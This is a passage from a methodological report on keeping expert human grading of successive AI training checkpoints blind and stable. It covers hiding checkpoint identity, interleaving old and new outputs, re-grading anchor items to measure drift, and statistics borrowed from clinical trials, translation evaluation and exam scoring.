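| Grader scores | Tend to rise during training, and may also anchor the expert | Hide them until the expert has submitted the final grade |
| Prompts | Reveal the round if each checkpoint gets new ones | Draw prompts for every round from the same pool |
| The model's remarks about itself | May include a version name | Replace the name with a neutral one |
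| Page layout | Changes when engineers update the grading tool | Display every output in the same version of the tool |

Replacing a version name changes the text slightly, so the key holder should apply the same rule to every checkpoint and keep the original text.

Removing checkpoint labels achieves little if each round contains only the newest checkpoint, because the experts can tell from the date which checkpoint they are grading. Blinding therefore depends on mixing outputs from different checkpoints in the same session.

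The experts need to know the rubric and the general purpose of the work. The developer can truthfully tell them that outputs come from different points in training, that later versions may be better or worse, and that the order is random. It should not tell them which checkpoints a session includes, how earlier ones scored, or whether it suspects a fault in the grader. It should tell them that it is withholding this information and will share it after the campaign. This avoids deceiving the experts and gives them less reason to guess.

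Casual conversation can undo all this. If an engineer joins a call and mentions that the latest run looks great, the remark can shape the experts' expectations for the whole session. Li and colleagues recommend separating the people who give treatment from those who assess it, keeping blinded and unblinded documents in separate files, and having every investigator sign a pledge to maintain the blinding. They also recommend recording whenever an assessor learns a patient's group. A grading coordinator who doesn't hold the key could keep a similar record and handle the experts' questions.

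Experts are harder to blind when they also help repair the grader or its rubric, as they do in the protocols of Ye and Benton and of Wang and colleagues. An expert who has spent an afternoon examining which features of the latest checkpoint's outputs mislead the grader will recognise those features the next day. A developer with enough specialists can have some work on repairs and others grade only blinded outputs. A developer with only a few can have them finish grading a round before seeing the disagreements, though they will still recognise the same features in the next round.

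The developer should also write down the blinding procedure. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, 18 of which relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding the assessors, but five did not explain how they kept the assessors blind. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether an outside laboratory held the key or the assessors were only asked not to look at the file name.

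Blinding takes some organisation, but it is probably easier than correcting the grades later. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical technique can reliably correct the bias once it is in the data. In checkpoint grading, a correction would have to estimate what each expert expected of each checkpoint, and those expectations may change as experts hear rumours about the training run.

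### What the text itself reveals

Removing checkpoint labels doesn't hide the model's style. Reinforcement learning can make answers longer, add headings and bullet points, or lead the model to end every answer with the same offer of help. An expert who has graded hundreds of outputs may recognise these patterns at once.

Language models leave recognisable traces in their writing. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five companies' chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on texts it hadn't seen, against 20% for random guessing. Word choice explained much of its success, but the traces remained when another language model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts.

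That result comes from a trained classifier telling apart models from different companies. Successive checkpoints of one model are usually much more alike, and a doctor reading for medical accuracy isn't looking for characteristic phrases, so experts will probably identify checkpoints much less often than a classifier would. But sensing that an output is from one of the newer checkpoints is enough for an expert to form an expectation.

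An expert can also recognise a style without knowing when it appeared. Someone new to the panel may notice that half the answers end with a summary table but not know whether the tables are new. An expert who has graded since the first round will remember that earlier answers had no tables. The experts who know the task best may therefore be the hardest to blind, so their grades are worth comparing with a newcomer's.

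Before experts start grading, developers can check whether an output's style reveals which checkpoint produced it. They can train a simple classifier to distinguish early from late outputs using only length, formatting and common phrases. If it does little better than chance, experts are unlikely to recognise the checkpoints from those features. If it is nearly always right, developers can see which features it relies on and decide whether to hide them.

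### Whether to make the style uniform

One way to hide a style is to have another language model rewrite every output in the same plain prose. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this may not remove every trace of the style. The rewriting model may also change what the experts are supposed to grade, for example by clarifying a confusing sentence, dropping a warning, or correcting a wrong dose.

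Style is often part of quality, as with the tone criteria in Wang and colleagues' study. If a developer cut every answer to 200 words, experts could no longer penalise a checkpoint for rambling, and rambling might be the fault the grader had missed.

Assessors in clinical trials face a similar choice. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which blinded assessors could plainly see the treatment, as when an X-ray showed the ceramic material used in the experimental operation. Hiding the ceramic would have hidden part of the bone being assessed. By contrast, Li and colleagues' blinded assessors worked from photographs, and the researchers had to exclude four of the 16 patients because the photographs didn't show the deeper parts of the wounds.

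A reasonable compromise is to standardise only the features that no grading criterion covers. Fonts, spacing and bullet symbols can usually be the same for every output. If the experts are grading overall quality, length, wording and organisation should stay as the model produced them.

For purely factual criteria, such as whether an answer gives the right dose, the developer can extract the relevant passage and show it to one expert in a standard format. A different expert can then grade the full original for overall quality. If a late checkpoint does better only on the full originals, the experts may be rewarding its style because it is new or because it is clearer. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does give the developer a reason to investigate how style affects the grades.

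### Asking experts to guess

The developer can test whether blinding worked by asking the experts to guess if each output in a sample came from early or late in training. Van der Ende and colleagues recommend a similar test for trials with imperfectly blinded assessors, though the stroke trial they studied didn't include one. They suggest that in a trial with two treatment groups, assessors shouldn't identify the right group significantly more than half the time.

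Experts should also be able to say that they are unsure. In 2004, the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index that allows for this:

**Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "unsure"**

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equally common. Suppose experts consider 100 late outputs, guess "late" for 55 and "early" for 25, and are unsure about 20. The index is (55 − 25) / 100, or 0.30.

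The developer needs a separate index for early outputs, because the first figure could be due only to a habit of answering "late". The table shows two possible results for 100 early outputs alongside the late ones.

| Outputs | Guessed late | Guessed early | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 late outputs | 55 | 25 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 100 early outputs, if experts can't tell them apart | 55 | 25 | 20 | −0.30 |
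| 100 early outputs, if experts can partly tell them apart | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the experts gave the same mix of answers whichever checkpoint they saw. They seem to think most outputs are late, which could affect their grades in general, but they can't distinguish late outputs from early ones. In the third row, both indexes are positive, so the experts can sometimes recognise the checkpoints.

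Chance can noticeably shift the index in samples of this size. If *c* is the share of correct guesses and *w* the share of wrong ones, the standard error of the index is √[(*c* + *w* − (*c* − *w*)²) / *n*]. For the 100 late outputs, that is √[(0.80 − 0.09) / 100], or 0.084, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.47. The true uncertainty is larger if a few experts made all the guesses, because each expert tends to rely on the same clues for every guess.

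It is better to ask experts for their guesses at the end of the campaign, because an expert who has to guess after every grade will start looking for clues. Li and colleagues describe a questionnaire from another trial that asked assessors what they guessed, how certain they were, what they had based the guess on, and whether anyone had accidentally revealed the answer. The reasons experts give can be more useful than the index because they can show the developer where information is leaking, for example if several experts mention the summary tables.

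### Why a correct guess may be harmless

Experts can guess correctly whether an output is early or late just because the late outputs are better. Suppose 70% of late outputs and 40% of early ones are good, and an expert guesses "late" for every good output and "early" for every bad one. The index is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40, for the late outputs, and 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20, for the early ones. Both are positive even though the expert used only the quality of the outputs, which the developer asked them to judge. A perfectly blinded panel would get a high index whenever training made a large difference to quality.

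Comparing outputs with the same grade can help separate the two explanations. The expert in this example would guess "late" for every good output from either checkpoint, and so couldn't tell late from early among equally good outputs. If experts can still tell late from early among outputs they all graded 7, they are probably using something besides quality. The check isn't perfect, because expectations may already have influenced which outputs received a 7, and two outputs with the same overall grade can have different strengths.

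Experts who recognise a checkpoint by its style may not let that affect their grades. The developer can directly measure how much knowing the checkpoint changes grades by copying the trials with two sets of assessors. Two experts independently grade each output, and one of them, chosen at random, sees the true checkpoint label.

Suppose experts who see the checkpoint labels give early outputs an average of 5.4 and late ones 6.6, while experts who don't see the labels give the same outputs 5.5 and 6.2. The labels increased the measured improvement from 0.7 to 1.2 points, so expectation accounts for 0.5 points of it. An expert who is strict with every output would lower the early and late averages about equally and hardly affect the measured improvement.

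This experiment measures the effect of knowing the checkpoint for certain, which is probably larger than the effect of guessing it from style. If the labels barely change the grades, the developer has less reason to worry about leaks that experts only half notice, but if they add half a point, even those leaks may matter. Participating experts should see labels only on outputs they won't grade again, and preferably only after the main campaign, because they will learn from the labels what a late checkpoint's outputs look like.

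## Mixing old and new outputs in the same session

If experts grade early and late outputs in one session, in random order, their standard that day applies to both. This is called interleaving. For checkpoints *j* and *k* graded in the same round *t*, the difference between the experts' averages, apart from noise, is

**E(k, t) − E(j, t) = [Q(k) − s(t)] − [Q(j) − s(t)] = Q(k) − Q(j)**

When experts grade old and new outputs in the same session, their strictness that day lowers both averages equally. Subtracting one average from the other removes this effect, so the developer doesn't need to know how strict the experts were.

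Similarly, subtracting the early checkpoint's grader–expert gap from the late one's gives the change in the grader's error between them. Suppose that, in the fourth round of the two invented cases, the experts had also graded fresh outputs from the first checkpoint.

| Case | Gap for checkpoint 4 | Gap for checkpoint 1, same session | Difference | Real change in the grader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
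| Sound grader, stricter experts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Failing grader, more lenient experts | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Checkpoint 4's gap is misleading in both cases. The difference is right, but it covers only what has changed since the first checkpoint. If the grader was already half a point too generous at the start, that half point cancels out too, so the developer still needs a careful check in the first round.

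### What does not cancel

Even when old and new outputs are interleaved, one output can influence the next grade. Suppose assimilation moves each grade a tenth of the way toward the quality of the previous output. In a shuffled session, outputs from both checkpoints follow the same mix of outputs on average, so both checkpoints' average grades move a tenth of the way toward the session's overall average. A true difference of 1 point shrinks to 0.9. Contrast, which moves grades away from the quality of the previous output, would stretch it to 1.1 if it were equally strong. In this simple model, when the order is random, neither effect can create a difference on average between equally good checkpoints or make the worse one look better.

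Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, measured carry-over by comparing two scores for the same translated sentence. Annotators scored each document sentence by sentence from 0 to 100, and also scored a copy in which some sentences had been deliberately corrupted. On average, unaltered sentences after a corrupted one scored 1.9 points lower than in the original document, and those before any corruption scored 0.3 points higher. The median change was zero in both groups, but in one document an unaltered sentence fell from 100 to 67.

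An effect of 1.9 points would be about 0.2 on a 10-point scale. A reader has some reason to distrust a sentence when the rest of its document is nonsense, so the effect may be smaller for separate answers to unrelated prompts.

A change in the experts' priorities is harder to deal with. In the earlier example of a new criterion for vague advice, the first checkpoint's average fell by 0.1 points and the fifth's by 0.6. Interleaving removes the shared 0.1-point drop from the comparison, but the fifth checkpoint still looks 0.5 points worse relative to the first than it would have under the original standard.

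### Lesson videos in random order

Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Observation Length and Presentation Order*, tested random order with recordings of 141 school lessons by 47 teachers. They randomly assigned eight trained raters to four conditions, two to each. In two conditions, the raters scored each 40-minute lesson as two 20-minute halves. One pair watched the halves in sequence, while the other watched halves from all the teachers in random order. The raters scored emotional support, instructional support and classroom organisation from 1 to 7.

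| Measure | Halves in sequence | Halves in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between halves, emotional support | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between halves, instructional support | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between halves, classroom organisation | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Reliability, emotional support | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Reliability, instructional support | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Reliability, classroom organisation | 0.71 | 0.81 |

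Both pairs watched the same footage, so the higher correlations when the halves were scored in sequence probably come from the raters. They rarely gave the second half a very different score from the one they had just given the first. An expert who grades 100 outputs from one checkpoint in a row might likewise form an impression from the first ten and carry it through the rest.

Drift also differed between the two conditions. Both raters who watched in sequence gave lower scores for emotional and instructional support as the weeks passed. The scores of the pair who watched in random order fluctuated but ended close to where they started. Scores for classroom organisation were fairly stable in both conditions.

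Each condition had only two raters, so the difference in drift may just reflect differences between the individuals, especially since it isn't obvious how random order would stop people becoming stricter. The gains in reliability were also small enough to be due to chance, and random order didn't clearly improve how well the scores predicted students' test results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about carry-over than about drift.

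### Three schedules for the same budget

Suppose training produces a checkpoint every two weeks, six in all, and the developer can afford 600 gradings.

The simplest schedule is to grade 100 outputs from each checkpoint when it is ready. Results arrive within days, and raters grade only the newest outputs. But six average grades aren't enough to estimate both the quality of six checkpoints and the five changes in rater severity between sessions, so a change in the average could come from either.

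The developer could instead save 100 outputs from each checkpoint, wait until training ends, and shuffle all 600 into a single grading campaign. The experts may still drift during the campaign, but random order spreads the drift across all six checkpoints. This gives the most precise comparisons for the money. But if the grader starts to fail at the second checkpoint, in week 4, nobody finds out until after week 12, when the model has already trained on a faulty reward for at least eight more weeks.

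Rolling rounds are a compromise. In the first round, the experts grade 100 outputs from the first checkpoint. In the second, they grade 60 from the second checkpoint and 40 from the first. From the third round on, they grade 60 from the new checkpoint, 20 from the previous one and 20 from the first. Each round uses outputs from the older checkpoints that the experts haven't seen before. The six rounds produce 15 averages, which is enough to estimate the 11 unknowns if severity affects every checkpoint in a round equally.

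| Schedule | Gradings from each new checkpoint | When a fault at checkpoint 2 can first appear | What the grades can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint per round | 100 | Week 4, but drift could explain it | Quality minus severity, but neither separately |
| Rolling rounds | 60, usually with 20 more in the next round | Week 4 | Changes in quality, severity and the grader's error since the first checkpoint |
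| All grading after training | 100 | After week 12 | Differences in quality and in the grader's error between any two checkpoints |

All three schedules require the same number of gradings here, but rolling rounds leave fewer for the newest outputs. To keep 100 gradings of new outputs per round, the developer would need about 167 gradings in each mixed round. The extra gradings are probably worthwhile when the results will decide whether to stop a run or replace the grader. Grading after training makes more sense for a research comparison that nobody needs until the end. A developer who uses rolling rounds could also check the earlier results with a final mixed session of 20 outputs from each of the six checkpoints, which would add 120 gradings.

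With rolling rounds, the developer should compare checkpoints within each round before combining the results. Medical researchers face the same issue in platform trials, which add new treatments while the trial is running. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* warns that comparing a new treatment with control patients who joined before it was available can bias the result, for example if standard care has changed. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* adds that time trends can cause bias when the share of patients assigned to each group changes over time.

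In rolling rounds, those shares vary by design. Suppose all the checkpoints deserve a 6 but the experts become 0.3 points stricter each round. By the fourth round, the first checkpoint's 180 grades average 5.8, because most date from the lenient early rounds. The fourth checkpoint's 60 grades average 5.1. The pooled grades make quality appear to fall by 0.7 points, even though both checkpoints average 5.1 within the fourth round.

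### Which expert should grade which outputs

The best evidence on how to divide outputs among experts comes from research on machine translation. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses human judgments to rank translation systems, and no annotator has time to score every translation. If a lenient annotator scores most of one system's translations, that system gets an unfair advantage.

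*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to simulate many smaller studies. Three translators had rated each output, so each simulated study could use a different selection of the ratings. The paper measured how often pairs of simulated studies agreed, meaning that every statistically significant difference in the first also appeared, in the same direction, in the second.

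For English to German, rankings were about twice as stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when the researchers placed no limits on who rated what. Giving each translator equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. Equal numbers cancel a translator's overall leniency, and using the same documents also cancels the difficulty of the text and any dislike the translator has for its subject.

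*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) advised using the same raters for corresponding sentences from different systems. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), each evaluator also scored all the translations of a given passage, and averaging three evaluators' scores gave more stable results than using one evaluator's. But when Riley and colleagues held the total number of ratings fixed, one rating for each output gave more stable rankings than two ratings for half as many documents. The developer of a medical model might spend most of the budget on new outputs and have two experts grade only a minority of outputs, enough to estimate reliability and link the experts' standards statistically.

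Uneven batches can distort scores even after a statistical adjustment. WMT adjusted for differences between annotators by subtracting the average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, sometimes separately for each batch. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, points out that a batch can have a high average because the annotator was lenient or because the translations were good, and the adjustment removes both effects.

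When WMT began assigning whole documents, many batches no longer contained every system. Knowles tested the effect by removing the human translations and recalculating the rankings. Ideally, the other systems would have stayed in the same order. The order changed in 18 of 25 rankings based on whole documents, compared with 4 of 21 based on individually assigned sentences, where nearly every batch had included every system. Many of the changes were just swaps between two similar systems.

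The same adjustment would hide progress in checkpoint grading. In the fourth round of the first invented case, the true qualities are 6.5 for the new checkpoint, 6.0 for the previous one and 5.0 for the first. A 60/20/20 mixture of their outputs averages 6.1, so subtracting the round's average leaves the new checkpoint only 0.4 points above zero. Subtracting the first checkpoint's average in that round instead gives the correct improvement of 1.5 points.

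### A round of 100 outputs

Suppose four experts share a round of 100 outputs, with 25 each. The person who holds the checkpoint key can prepare it as follows.

1. Draw 60 prompts at random from the pool used in every round.
2. Collect the new checkpoint's answers to all 60. For 20 of the prompts, chosen at random, also collect answers from the previous checkpoint and the first. This makes 100 outputs.
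3. Give each expert five of the prompts that have three answers and ten of those that have one. Each expert then grades 15 new outputs, 5 from the previous checkpoint and 5 from the first, and grades all the answers to any prompt they receive.
4. Shuffle each expert's outputs separately, so that every run of five contains three new outputs, one from the previous checkpoint and one from the first. Keep answers to the same prompt apart.
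5. Give every output a random code, and have the expert submit each grade before opening the next output.

Balancing each run of five matters because a purely random order might leave most of the new outputs until the expert is tired. The separate shuffles matter if several experts grade the same outputs. If they all saw a mediocre new answer straight after three terrible old ones, the contrast could affect all their grades and wouldn't average out.

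*Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia* (Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method with nine people reading brain scans. Each read 45 scans twice over two months, once with a computer-generated report and once without, in an order unique to that reader. This was meant to limit learning and anchoring, but the study did not test how well it worked. In 14 imaging experiments, however, about a fifth of those reviewed in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, every reader saw one type of image first and the other second.

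Old outputs must come from the old model under its original conditions. The developer should either generate a reserve of outputs when each checkpoint is ready or save the checkpoint along with its instructions and sampling settings. Over six rounds, this schedule uses 220 outputs from the first checkpoint, 80 from each of the next four and 60 from the last.

A single round is fairly imprecise. If grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a comparison of 60 new outputs with 20 from the first checkpoint has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points. Comparing answers to the same prompts can reduce this margin, because some prompts are harder than others.

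The change in the grader's error is easier to measure because the grader and the experts score the same outputs, so much of the variation cancels. If their scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.8, the margin is about 0.5 points. The round would probably detect the 1.2-point error in the second invented case but could easily miss a 0.3-point error.

The 20 outputs from the first checkpoint also give a rough estimate of the experts' drift, since the checkpoint hasn't changed. In the first invented case, the average grade for these outputs would fall from 5.0 in the first round to about 4.1 in the fourth. The margin of error is about 0.7 points because the outputs are new each time. Grading the same outputs in both rounds would reduce it.

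Rolling rounds can also give some warning that the experts' priorities have changed. The experts compare most checkpoints with the first one twice, once when the checkpoint is new and again a round later. If a checkpoint's lead over the first shrinks from 1 point to almost nothing between the two comparisons, the experts may have started to value different qualities. The margin of error for one such change is about 1.2 points, so a developer should look for a pattern over several checkpoints.

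Knowles and Lo worry that annotators would tire of scoring every system's version of the same passage, especially if the versions were similar. A WMT comparison can include 15 systems, whereas here an expert sees at most three answers to a prompt. Length may be the larger concern, since three 2,000-word research plans for the same prompt are a lot to read in one session.

### Showing two checkpoints side by side

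In the most extreme form of interleaving, experts see two checkpoints' answers to the same prompt side by side and choose the better one. An expert who has become one point stricter about everything will still make the same choice. The developer should randomise which answer appears on the left, because position can affect the choice.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or just chose the better of two.

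| Result | One at a time | Two side by side, marking errors | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which is better, Chinese to English (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on which is better, English to German (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Same error marked in both translations, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Same error marked in both translations, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |
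| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The largest improvement was in consistency. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them together were much more likely to mark it in both. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it improved agreement only slightly and produced more ties. The one-at-a-time ratings dated from 2023 and the others from 2024, so some of the improvement may have come from the translators' extra year of practice.

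Side-by-side comparison doesn't protect against a change in the expert's priorities. Suppose an old answer deserves 6 for accuracy and 8 for brevity, and a new one deserves 8 and 5. An expert who counts accuracy twice as much as brevity prefers the new answer, by 7.0 to 6.7. If the expert later weights them equally, the old answer wins by 7.0 to 6.5. The new checkpoint's win rate would fall even though neither answer had changed.

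A choice between two answers also doesn't show how good either one is. If the grader gives the old answer a 7 and the new one an 8, an expert who prefers the new answer agrees with the grader's order but might have scored them 4 and 5. Preferences can reveal that a grader overrates new outputs relative to old ones, but not that it overrates both equally. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) describe the same limit for machine translation in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, noting that relative preferences make long-term improvement difficult to track.

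Experts can avoid this limit by scoring each answer while seeing the answers together. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators who scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with one to four versions on the screen. With three versions, the average time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by only about half a point on average.

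The number of versions on the screen had a larger effect on the scores. All ten systems, including a human translator, averaged higher when annotators saw several versions than when they saw one. The weakest system rose from 58.0 with one version to 64.5 with three, while the top-scoring one rose only from 80.4 to 83.2. A developer who switched from one answer to three halfway through training could mistake a similar rise for progress, or conclude that the grader had become too strict. It is therefore best to choose one layout before the first round and keep it throughout.

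Scores for answers shown side by side still shift with how strict the experts are, so they need the same comparison with the first checkpoint as any other grades. Seeing two answers together may also help experts recognise the newer checkpoint's style, which is a reason to keep grading some answers on their own.

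## Re-grading anchor items to measure drift

Fresh outputs from the first checkpoint give only a rough estimate of drift, because one batch may happen to be better than another. Anchor items, which the experts grade twice, remove that source of error.

### Choosing and hiding the anchors

1. In the first round, save every output with its grade, the expert's name and the date. Choose the anchors at random from the whole round, since the experts' standards may still be settling during its first days.
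2. In a later round, give each anchor a new code and shuffle the anchors among the new outputs. Keep the rubric and page layout the same.
3. For each anchor, subtract the later grade from the first one, then average these differences.

The result estimates the experts' severity in round *t*:

**ŝ(t) = average of (first-round grade − round-*t* grade)**

Subtracting this from the visible gap gives the grader's estimated error:

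**corrected gap = [G(k) − E(k, t)] − ŝ(t)**

Each expert's share of the anchors should match their share of the new outputs. Otherwise, the correction may mostly reflect drift in an expert who graded few of the new outputs. If experts re-grade their own anchors, the differences show how each expert's grading has changed. Swapping anchors between experts makes them less likely to remember an old grade, but it adds the lasting differences between experts to the noise.

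Anchors are still needed when two experts grade every round. Zhang and Esposito had two reviewers score recordings from the same batches of AI-led job interviews, and one scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other. The stricter reviewer's arrival had hidden an improvement in the AI interviewer, and Zhang and Esposito adjusted for it by comparing the reviewers within each batch. But if both reviewers had become stricter together, the adjusted scores would have fallen as if the interviewer had become worse. Zhang and Esposito had to assume that this hadn't happened. Re-grading some old recordings would have tested that assumption.

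### How many anchors a round needs

The standard error of the drift estimate is the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of anchors. With 60 anchors and a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the standard error is 1.0/√60, or about 0.13 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.25 points.

Comparing 60 outputs from the first round with 60 different ones from the same checkpoint would be much less precise than re-grading the same 60. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error is √(2.0²/60 + 2.0²/60), or 0.37. Each set would need 480 outputs to match the precision of re-grading the 60 anchors.

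The advantage of anchors depends on how consistently the experts grade. If *r* is the correlation between the first and second grades, and the grades are equally spread both times, then

**standard deviation of the differences = standard deviation of the grades × √[2(1 − *r*)]**

The standard deviation of 1.0 for the differences assumes a correlation of 0.875. If the correlation were only 0.5, the standard deviation would be 2.0 and the standard error would double to 0.26, which is still smaller than 0.37.

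To have an 80% chance of detecting a given shift at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

**number of anchors = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / shift²**

Detecting a shift of 0.3 points requires about 87 anchor items. Sixty would detect it 64% of the time, and detecting a shift of 0.2 points would take 196.

These figures are for a single test. A developer who tests for drift in each of five later rounds has up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Testing at the 1% level each time keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, but raises the number of anchors needed to detect a 0.3-point shift to about 130.

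Checking for drift more often makes false alarms more common. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied the reverse of the problem in checkpoint grading, where the human labels on a set of anchors are fixed but the language-model judge may change. The judge re-scores the anchors at regular intervals among new outputs. An ordinary significance test run after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

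Li's alternative treats each anchor as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bettor's money isn't expected to grow, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks. This method identified a switch between two Gemini models as a change of judge in all 60 runs. A developer who tests once per round can use the stricter 1% level, but one who wants to check after every anchor needs a method like Li's.

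Li also shows that if the judge re-scores the anchors too rarely, a change in the judge can trigger an alarm about the product before the anchor scores show the real cause. For the same reason, the experts should re-grade anchors in every round in which the developer might act on the gap.

### Correcting the two invented cases

By the fourth round, the experts have become 0.9 points stricter in one of the two invented cases and 0.9 points more lenient in the other. Re-grading anchors that averaged 5.0 in the first round would reveal both changes.

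| Case | Anchors, round 1 | Anchors, round 4 | Estimated severity | Visible gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound grader, stricter experts | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Failing grader, more lenient experts | 5.0 | 5.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The same estimates can correct the experts' averages. In the first case, the correction raises the fourth checkpoint's average from 5.6 to 6.5. In the second, it lowers the average from 6.2 to 5.3, slightly below the third checkpoint's true quality of 5.4. A developer who applied the correction in every round would see that the model had stopped improving.

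Real estimates would be less exact, because both the visible gap and the drift estimate contain noise. Suppose the differences between the grader's and experts' scores for 60 new outputs have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The visible gap then has a standard error of 0.15. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the corrected gap has a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.13²), or 0.20, and a 95% margin of about 0.4 points.

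In the first case, the grader's error would be between −0.4 and 0.4 points. The developer could conclude that expert drift explains most of the 0.9-point gap, but couldn't rule out a small fault in the grader. In the second case, the error would be between 0.8 and 1.6 points, which is clearly a fault.

### Trend scoring in exams

Testing organisations call this procedure trend scoring. When an exam reuses a question, the new raters re-score some of the old answers, and analysts compare the two sets of scores.

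The answers re-graded are often not a random sample. Donoghue and Sgammato describe a proportional design, which keeps the original mix of scores, and a balanced design, which takes equal numbers of answers at each score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a recurring test of American pupils, combines the two, partly to include enough answers with rare scores to diagnose and correct mistakes in how raters apply the rubric.

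In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) calculated how such designs affect the usual statistics and found that both the rate of exact agreement and the t-statistic, which tests for a change in the average, can be seriously misleading.

Exact agreement depends on the mix of original scores in the re-graded sample, even when the raters' behavior doesn't change. Suppose 80% of the original answers scored 1 and the rest scored 2, and the new raters give the same score to 90% of the 1s and 60% of the 2s. Exact agreement is 84% in a sample that keeps the original mix, but 75% in one with equal numbers of 1s and 2s. Weighting the balanced sample to match the original mix brings the figure back to 84%. Donoghue and colleagues warn that this kind of reweighting corrects the expected value, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

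An extreme example from the 2025 report shows the problem with averages. In it, the new raters give half the answers a 1 and half a 2, whatever the original score was.

| Answers first scored 1 | Answers first scored 2 | First average | Second average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 stricter |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 more lenient |

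The raters behave identically in all three rows, so the apparent drift comes only from the choice of answers to re-grade. This is regression toward the mean. An unusually high first score is often partly luck, so the second score tends to be lower.

The same thing would happen to a developer who chose only the best first-round outputs as anchors. If the average grade is 5 and the grades have a reliability of 0.8, outputs first graded 8 would average 5 + 0.8 × (8 − 5), or 7.4, the second time. The experts would seem 0.6 points stricter even though their standards had not changed. Anchors chosen because two experts disagreed can also mislead. When annotators re-scored texts for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, the scores changed more for texts on which they had originally disagreed more.

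The simplest remedy is to choose anchors at random. If the developer needs extra anchors at rare grades, they can select them using one expert's first-round grades and use a second expert's grades from the same round as the baseline.

Donoghue and Sgammato's "conditional analysis" works in this way. Take all the answers that the first rater scored *k*. Let x̄ₖ be the average score that a second rater gave them on the original occasion, and ȳₖ the average that the later raters gave. Both averages regress toward the mean equally, so a difference between them is evidence of drift. One way to combine the differences is

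**E = Σ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²SEₖ²)**

Here wₖ is how common score *k* was in the original scoring, and SEₖ is the standard error of the difference at that score. If the raters haven't changed, E should usually fall between −2 and 2.

Averages treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of grades. The report therefore also tests an ordinal measure, Cliff's d, which uses only the order of the scores. It compares every score in one set with every score in the other:

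**d = (pairs in which the first set's score is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs**

For example, comparing each of the scores 6, 7, 9 and 10 with each of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 8 gives 20 pairs. The first set's score is higher in 16 pairs, lower in three and tied in one, so d is (16 − 3)/20, or 0.65.

Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, repeating each one 1,000 times. They varied the number of answers from 50 to 1,000, the number of score categories from two to five, the raters' severity, and how sharply the raters distinguished good answers from bad ones.

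The ordinary paired t-test kept false alarms under control with the proportional design but produced far too many with the balanced design. The mixed design was usually in between. The paired version of Cliff's d had much the same problem. The conditional tests raised false alarms about 2% of the time or less on average with every design.

The weighted conditional test based on averages detected 79% of all the simulated changes, and its ordinal counterpart detected 78%. Using the ordinal measure made little difference, although the simulated scores were fairly symmetrical, which may have favoured averages. The choice of anchors mattered much more. The tests were much better at detecting changes in severity than changes in how sharply raters distinguished between answers.

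### Hidden repeats in a study of "rather than"

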